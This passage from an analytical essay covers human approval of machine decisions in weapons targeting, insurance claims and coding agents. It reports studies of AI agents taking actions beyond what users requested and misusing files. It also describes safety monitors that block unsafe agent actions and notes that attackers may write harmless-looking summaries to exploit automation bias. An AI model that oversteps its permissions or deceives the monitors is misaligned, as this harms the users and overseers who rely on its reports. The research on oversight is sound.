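Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The added benefit of showing the combined effect instead of the log is uncertain. After adjustment, the fourth screen, which showed the combined effect, reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a request was unsafe because of a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 out of 30 with each screen. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

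The volunteers also refused more legitimate requests as the screens showed more information. Many legitimate requests could be refused in practice, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe and a real firm would expect far fewer. If 100 out of 10,000 requests were unsafe and the rates in the table held, replacing the first screen with the fourth would stop about 31 more unsafe requests and lead people to refuse about 580 more legitimate ones. The rates might not hold, since people who rarely see an unsafe request tend to stop looking for one.

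The fourth screen also requires people to trust whatever writes the statement. In a report on AI safety priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note that Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to produce harmless-looking summaries that exploit automation bias. Hossain and colleagues use a monitor that writes the statement based on what the agent does and never reads the agent's own account. They have not yet tested whether people notice when the monitor is wrong.

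In a separate test with 120 unsafe requests, the monitor caught 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. When Hossain and colleagues let it block actions without asking a person, one agent's unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs and another's from 58 to 7. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. A firm could let such a monitor block the clear violations and ask people only about the "unknown" cases.

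### Recording what stayed off the screen

A hash of the operator's screen would not show that the software had left something out. Suppose the strike software holds two reports about the truck, one mentioning ammunition and one mentioning water, and displays only the first. The screen and its hash would be the same if the software had never received the second report. The hash in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme has the same weakness, because it covers only what the console presented to the operator.

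To find the omission, an inspector needs a list of what the software could have displayed. Something other than that software should write the list before the software makes its selection. For example, the database that receives intelligence reports could hash each one on arrival and send outsiders a Merkle root every few minutes. If the report about water arrived at 13:20, a root sent well before the strike at 14:03 would cover it, and the armed force could not later pretend that the report came too late.

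The list cannot include information that nobody entered, such as the public information that, according to Semafor, showed a school at the Minab site. But a list with no recent entries would still be a warning sign.

For each approval, the record should cover four things.

1. Sources and their age. Record who supplied each important fact, when they observed it and when someone last checked it. The date of the file is not enough, because an analyst who corrects a spelling mistake in a ten-year-old report gives the file a new date. The record should also show which sources drew on others. Hossain and colleagues' monitor does this for files by keeping a list of everything that went into each one. When they removed those links, the share of violations it caught that depended on earlier steps fell from 86% to 60%.
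2. What the software filtered out. Keep the discarded items, or at least their hashes, with the rule that excluded each one. An inspector should be able to see that the software dropped 200 reports because they were old and one because it contradicted the others.
3. How it ranked the options. Save the scores, the version of the program and the options that it placed lower, including waiting and doing nothing. A truck might head the list because it was the greatest threat or merely because it was the closest.
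4. What the operator opened. Record which reports and pictures the operator called up, for how long, and which warnings the operator dismissed. An opened report may have gone unread. An unopened one shows that the operator decided without it, unless a colleague read it out.

This record is more sensitive than the approval itself because it could reveal informants and the limits of a state's satellites, so outsiders should hold only its hashes until an inspection. Requiring complete information before every action can also block legitimate work. When Hossain and colleagues withheld some of the monitor's data and let it block every "unknown" case, the agent completed only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks.

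### Judging without the machine

Gubrud and Altmann propose a stricter remedy. A commander would need enough information to tell combatants from civilians and to weigh the likely harm "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". A commander without that information would have to hold fire.

Nobody who operates a weapon remotely could obey this literally. A drone's computer compresses the video before sending it, software draws thermal images from heat measurements, and most people can't read raw radar data. Gubrud and Altmann presumably don't object to all such processing, but they don't say which kinds they would allow.

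The computers on Vincennes had the correct altitude when the crew had it wrong, so if Rogers had ignored processed data, he would have lost the best evidence that the aircraft was climbing. The duty to hold fire would have saved the airliner, because nobody on the ship could see what kind of aircraft it was, but it would also have protected a real F-14 on its way to attack. Gubrud and Altmann's exemption for fast defences covers incoming missiles and shells, so it would not clearly have allowed Rogers to fire on a piloted aircraft. Their rule shifts some of the danger from passengers to sailors, which is defensible, but a captain who believes the ship is under attack may not follow it.

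In Minab, more preprocessing might have helped, because a program that compared old and new satellite images could have flagged the new walls. The reviewers apparently needed fresher evidence, whether or not a machine had processed it.

A more workable rule would let machines present the evidence but require the commander to judge it without seeing the machine's conclusion. Steadying a video or plotting altitude as a line helps a person see what is happening, whereas a label such as "hostile, 92%" makes it easy to skip the judgement. The distinction isn't perfect, because software that adds no labels may still select which video to display, so the record of filtered material would have to cover that selection.

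Inspectors could check whether commanders followed such a rule. The console would first show the picture without a label and prompt the commander to identify the target, then reveal the machine's answer. The log would record the sequence of these steps. Inspectors could also give the same unlabelled material to another officer to see whether the material supports the decision. Rogers had less than four minutes during a gun battle and might not have had time for the extra step, but officers who approve a list of fixed targets before a campaign begins usually would have time for it.

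## Judging whether an approval was a decision

An operator with accurate information and plenty of time may still approve a strike without thinking about it. The signature is as valid as it would be after careful thought, and the log has the same entries. These records don't show whether the operator made a real choice and could have refused.

### What a launch code proves

American nuclear launch codes are a clear example of an approval that proves only who gave an order. The president carries a card of codes and, to order a strike, reads one to an officer at the Pentagon, who uses it to confirm that the caller is the president. The launch crews then receive an order with separate codes, which they compare with codes they keep in a safe.

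None of these checks tests whether the strike is lawful or wise. A president who was drunk or believed a false alarm would read out the same code as one who had spent an hour with advisers. Officers must refuse a clearly illegal order, but a valid code doesn't help them recognise one. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

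The president's nuclear codes stop impostors without delaying the president, as their designers intended. Like the codes, an operator's signature on a strike order is evidence of who gave the approval.

### What counts as human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, attribute part of the phrase's success to "constructive ambiguity", since states can support it while disagreeing about what it requires.

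*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a Human Rights Watch memorandum for UN talks in 2016, calls for human control over each attack, not only over the operation as a whole. It argues that people can feel empathy for a potential victim and notice cues such as tone of voice and body language. A drone operator watching silent video gets few of these cues, so control over each attack doesn't guarantee the judgment that Human Rights Watch values.

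Someone who switches on an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, therefore recommends limiting the weapon to certain targets, areas and times, keeping it away from civilians, and letting a person supervise it and step in. The user should have enough control to be reasonably certain of the attack's effects.

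Amoroso and Tamburrini give people three jobs: catch the machine's mistakes, answer for the attack and make the moral decision. They adapt a five-level scale of control.

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it.
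5. A program selects and attacks targets by itself, following goals that people set beforehand.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require level 1 or 2 unless states agreed on an exception. They might accept level 3 for fixed targets that people had chosen during planning, and level 4 for defending an occupied site against rockets. The truck strike is at level 3 because the drone's software selected the target. Under their default rule, even a perfect record of the operator's approval would not make that strike acceptable.

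The US directive on autonomous weapons requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch thinks "control" is more likely than "judgment" to mean that a person can reverse a machine's decision about a particular attack. Israel, which also prefers "judgment", told the UN talks that people already exercise it when they design, test and deploy weapons. If judgment at those stages is enough, a state could meet the standard without anyone judging the target of a particular attack.

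| Condition | Signature | Log | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person controls each attack | Shows approval, if it covers the exact target | Shows which attacks had an approval | May show whether the person or the software picked the target |
| The weapon has limits on targets, area and time | Can cover the limits | Can reveal attacks outside them | Can show what the weapon hit |
| No civilians are nearby | Nothing | Shows whether anyone checked | Shows only what the sensors detected |
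| A person can stop the attack | Nothing | Shows earlier refusals and stop commands | May show whether there was time |
| A person catches the machine's mistakes | Nothing | Shows refusals, but not missed mistakes | Lets another officer judge the same picture |
| Someone answers for the attack | Identifies the key, and so its registered holder | Shows who gave which order | May show who was at the console |
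| A person makes the moral decision | Nothing | Nothing | At most, signs of attention |
| The design allows appropriate judgment | Nothing | Shows how long operators had | Shows what they could see |

### Rejecting a claim in 1.2 seconds

Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how this worked at Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers. A program checked whether Cigna accepted each test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. According to former employees, claims that failed this check went to company doctors, who signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. One of these doctors said it took only 10 seconds to sign 50.

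Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors rejected over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at that pace.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. Alan Muney, who led the team that built the system, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to reject. He may be right about many of them, since a program can compare a diagnosis with a list as well as a doctor can. But a patient who receives a letter with a doctor's signature will reasonably assume that the doctor considered the case.

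Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency, although he would have needed a test to get one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal such rejections, so the number of successful appeals could be small even if many rejections were wrong.

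Reporters used internal records, including monthly scorecards of the cases each doctor had cleared, to learn how quickly the doctors worked. The signatures on the letters did not show this.

Patients sued Cigna over the system in July 2023. Since January 2025, California has required insurers to have a licensed professional, not AI, decide whether care is medically necessary. Regulators there will need evidence of how the professionals review cases, because a doctor can sign a program's answer as quickly as before.

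### Twenty seconds for each target

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, revealed that the Israeli army had used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Fortune (2024), the investigation's intelligence sources said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The list reportedly reached 37,000 names at one point. The sources said that the army knew Lavender was only 90% accurate.

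According to a passage reproduced in Longreads (2024), early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to thoroughly check its reasons or the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was male.

If one name in ten was wrong, careful reviewers should have rejected about 100 of every 1,000. Checking that the target was male would have missed most of those errors, because a man whom Lavender had mistaken for a militant would pass.

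The army replied that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the relevant definitions under international law, according to The Conversation. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), a legal comparison of the two accounts, finds them partly consistent and raises the question of what happened after the machine's initial assessment. Both accounts could be true, because the army described what analysts have to do and the sources described what they did. A log of how long each analyst spent on each target and what intelligence they opened would settle much of the dispute.

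Criticism continued in September 2026, when Kurz interviewed the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak for *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* about an analysis that found that Lavender violated international humanitarian law. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI gave mass bombing "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". The concern extends beyond Israel. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a hearing in Washington that September warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it.

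### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Automation bias is one reason people approve too readily. Another is approval fatigue, which develops when requests keep coming. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent develop this fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The problem could affect many products, since *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent systems asked people to approve actions while the agent worked.

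Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of such approvals. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

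The drop suggests fatigue, although testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue can't explain why about 83% approved the dangerous command early in a session. They may have trusted the agent, failed to understand the command, or cared little about a test project that wasn't theirs.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it used the study to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check. That check blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and missed only six that testers had caught. The check may well prevent more harm than a tired person, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

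Asking less often doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action let about 40% of the excessive ones through. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. They received about 11 requests instead of 18, but let 60% of the excessive actions through. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The two designs differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show that fewer requests caused the worse result.

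People's own accounts are more flattering. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of 107 software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were different people from Anthropic's testers, but the contrast is a reason not to rely on an operator's own statement that they read a request.

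Some requests give even a careful person little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not make the effects clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the file will do. The paper presents a system that holds back the agent's changes until the user has seen their actual effects on the files. This works for files because the user can restore them, but it would not work for a missile launch, whose effects can't be held back.

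People seem to engage more when asked to approve a whole plan than when asked to approve a single step. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections may just be requests for a better plan. Still, a firm could ask people to judge a plan and use software to check that each step stays within it.

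### Measuring how people review

An inspector can't read an operator's mind but can check whether the operator had the time, information and freedom to decide.

Time per decision is most useful for ruling out a proper review. The inspector first times competent people as they do the required checks. If nobody can read a patient's file in less than a minute, a doctor who signed after 1.2 seconds didn't read it, unless they had seen it earlier. A long time proves much less, because the doctor might have been on the phone. Even careful reading may not be enough, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers showed.

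An inspector can learn little from the refusal rate without knowing how many requests should have been refused. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, which would be the right rate if 97% of the commands were harmless. If 30 of 1,000 requests are bad, a perfect reviewer refuses those 30. Someone who refuses 30 at random has the same refusal rate but will stop only about one bad request.

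The record of what each operator opened can show which operators relied only on the machine's summary. The number of requests in a shift limits how much time an operator could have spent on each. An operator who handles 480 requests in eight hours has an average of one minute for each, without breaks.

An operator's power to refuse is harder to measure. The inspector should look at what happened after earlier refusals, including whether a superior overruled the operator or moved them to another job. The inspector should also check whether refusing takes more effort than approving, such as a form and a phone call instead of one click. Interviews help, preferably without the operator's commander present.

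People can game all of these measures once they know about them.

| Measure | How people could game it |
|---|---|
| Time per decision | Wait before clicking |
| Refusal rate | Refuse a few unimportant requests |
| Information opened | Open every file and close it unread |
| Workload | Add people to the roster who do no reviews, or count a batch as one decision |
| Power to refuse | Make refusal easy on the screen and punish it later |
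| Planted errors caught | Warn colleagues, or plant only obvious errors |

Using several measures together makes a careful review harder to fake. An operator who waits 30 seconds and opens every file without reading it will look diligent on two measures but will probably still miss planted errors.

### Planting errors

An organisation can test its approvers by planting requests that a careful person should refuse. Airports test their X-ray screeners in a similar way during ordinary work. Software occasionally adds an image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a real bag, records whether the screener notices it and then reveals the test.

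Suppose an armed force plants 50 wrong targets in a training exercise, such as ambulances that the software labels as troop carriers. Its operators catch 15, or 30%. Because 50 is a small sample, the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson method, a standard way to estimate this uncertainty, gives a 95% interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.3, n is 50 and z is 1.96. The formula gives (0.338 ± 0.133) ÷ 1.077, or about 19% to 44%.

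The armed force can conclude that its operators miss most errors of this kind, but it has too few cases to rank its units. A unit that caught 20 of 50 would have an interval of about 28% to 54%, so its better score could easily be luck. Estimating the rate to within about five percentage points would require roughly 320 planted errors. The formula also assumes that the results are independent. If five operators judged ten cases each, one exhausted operator could account for many of the misses, and the real uncertainty would be larger.

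Planted errors suit training much better than combat. In Anthropic's test, only the text on the screen was false, so approving it had no effect. An armed force would need to be equally certain that approving a planted target could never release a missile. The mechanism that prevents this might fail or block a real launch. Operators who know about the tests could also hesitate over a real attacker, or approve a doubtful target because they assume it is fake. At an airport, a mistaken alarm usually leads only to a bag search.

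Catch rates measured in training are probably too high, because people tend to pay more attention when they know they are in an exercise, and exercises usually contain many more errors than real work. One compromise is to give operators old cases on their usual consoles between missions, mixing correct targets with ones that later proved wrong. Firms can more easily plant errors in ordinary work, as airports do, because a payment gateway can discard a test payment after someone approves it.

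### Does signing make people more careful?

Critics argue that requiring a signature can be worse than not requiring one, because it lets an organisation present a machine's output as a person's decision. Ben Daniel makes this argument about Gaza, and Cigna's letters are a civilian example. The requirement can also shift blame unfairly. If a commander gives one operator 480 targets in a shift and one is a school, the operator's name is on the approval, even though the commander made careful review impossible.

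The case for signatures is that a named person has a reason to take care and that a court can punish someone who doesn't. Human Rights Watch argues that a duty of human control would make commanders and operators liable for unlawful attacks, because they would choose when weapons fire on targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that without such a person, a prosecutor may be unable to prove the intent, knowledge or recklessness that a war crime requires. A signature identifies someone to question, though it doesn't prove any of these mental states.

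There is little evidence that signing an approval makes people more careful. Cigna's doctors signed rejections without opening the files, according to former colleagues. Anthropic's testers had little reason to fear blame, so their results don't show how people behave when they expect to be held responsible for a mistake. An armed force could test the effect of signing during training by having some operators sign under their own names and others approve anonymously, then comparing how many planted errors each group caught.

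The critics are right that a signature alone permits rubber-stamping. But removing Cigna's signatures would not have made anyone open a file, and would have made it harder to find out who had rejected which claims. It would be better to limit how many approvals one person may give in a shift, record the time and information behind each one, and protect people who refuse. The commander who sets the workload should also sign for it, so that a court can hold the commander responsible if the operator never had time to decide.
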